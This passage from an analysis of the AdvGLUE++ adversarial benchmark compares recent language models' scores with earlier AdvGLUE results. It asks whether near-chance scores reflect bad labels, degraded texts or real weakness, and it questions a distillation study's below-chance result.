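| QNLI | 81% (73–87%) | 73% (60–83%) |
| RTE | 87% (78–96%) | 48% (42–58%) |

On the RTE items in AdvGLUE++, models from several developers all score close to chance. Grok 4 Fast got 55% of them right, compared with 96% of the RTE items in AdvGLUE. GPT-4 scored between 45% and 52% on the three RTE sets in 2023, so later models have barely improved. Results on QQP are similar, although the two models with the best overall averages reached about 61%.

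Bad labels would produce a shared ceiling like this. If 40% of the labels on a two-way task are wrong, a perfect reader scores 60%. Texts that no longer mean anything would also pull scores toward 50%. All 20 models scored higher on the film reviews in AdvGLUE++ than on those in AdvGLUE, as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had. This fits the same explanation, because a review can lose several words and still be obviously negative, whereas changing one name can change whether two texts agree.

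This is not proof, because the models learned from similar data and may share a weakness that the attacks found. QNLI also requires comparing two texts, and scores there fell by only eight points. Scores on AdvGLUE have not improved much either, so slow progress is not limited to AdvGLUE++, which nobody checked. In 2023, GPT-4 averaged 80% on the same five tasks in AdvGLUE's larger test set, and only three of these 20 models did better on the development set.

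The models do not share a ceiling on MNLI. Gemini 3 Flash got 70% and Claude Haiku 4.5 got 28%, so at least some of the low scores must have another cause. That cause may not be a lack of ability, since the tiny Qwen3.5-4B got 60%, twice the score of OpenAI's open model with 120 billion parameters. Perhaps one label dominates the set and some models happen to choose it more often.

A low score may also mean that a model can't do the task, rather than that the attack fooled it. Deniz and colleagues report that distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs, cut one Llama model's combined score on the two sets from 56.9 to 2.6, which they call a collapse in robustness. But random guessing would get about 47, so a model that scores 2.6 is probably not giving usable answers. They also show that distillation greatly changed the model's internal representations, which is consistent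 with either explanation. Scores on the unaltered sentences would help to show which is right.

Researchers still use AdvGLUE++. *Decomposed Trust* (Asante, Chowdhury and Li, 2025) tested compressed language models on the benchmark's SST-2, QQP and MNLI texts and concluded that compression generally makes models more robust.
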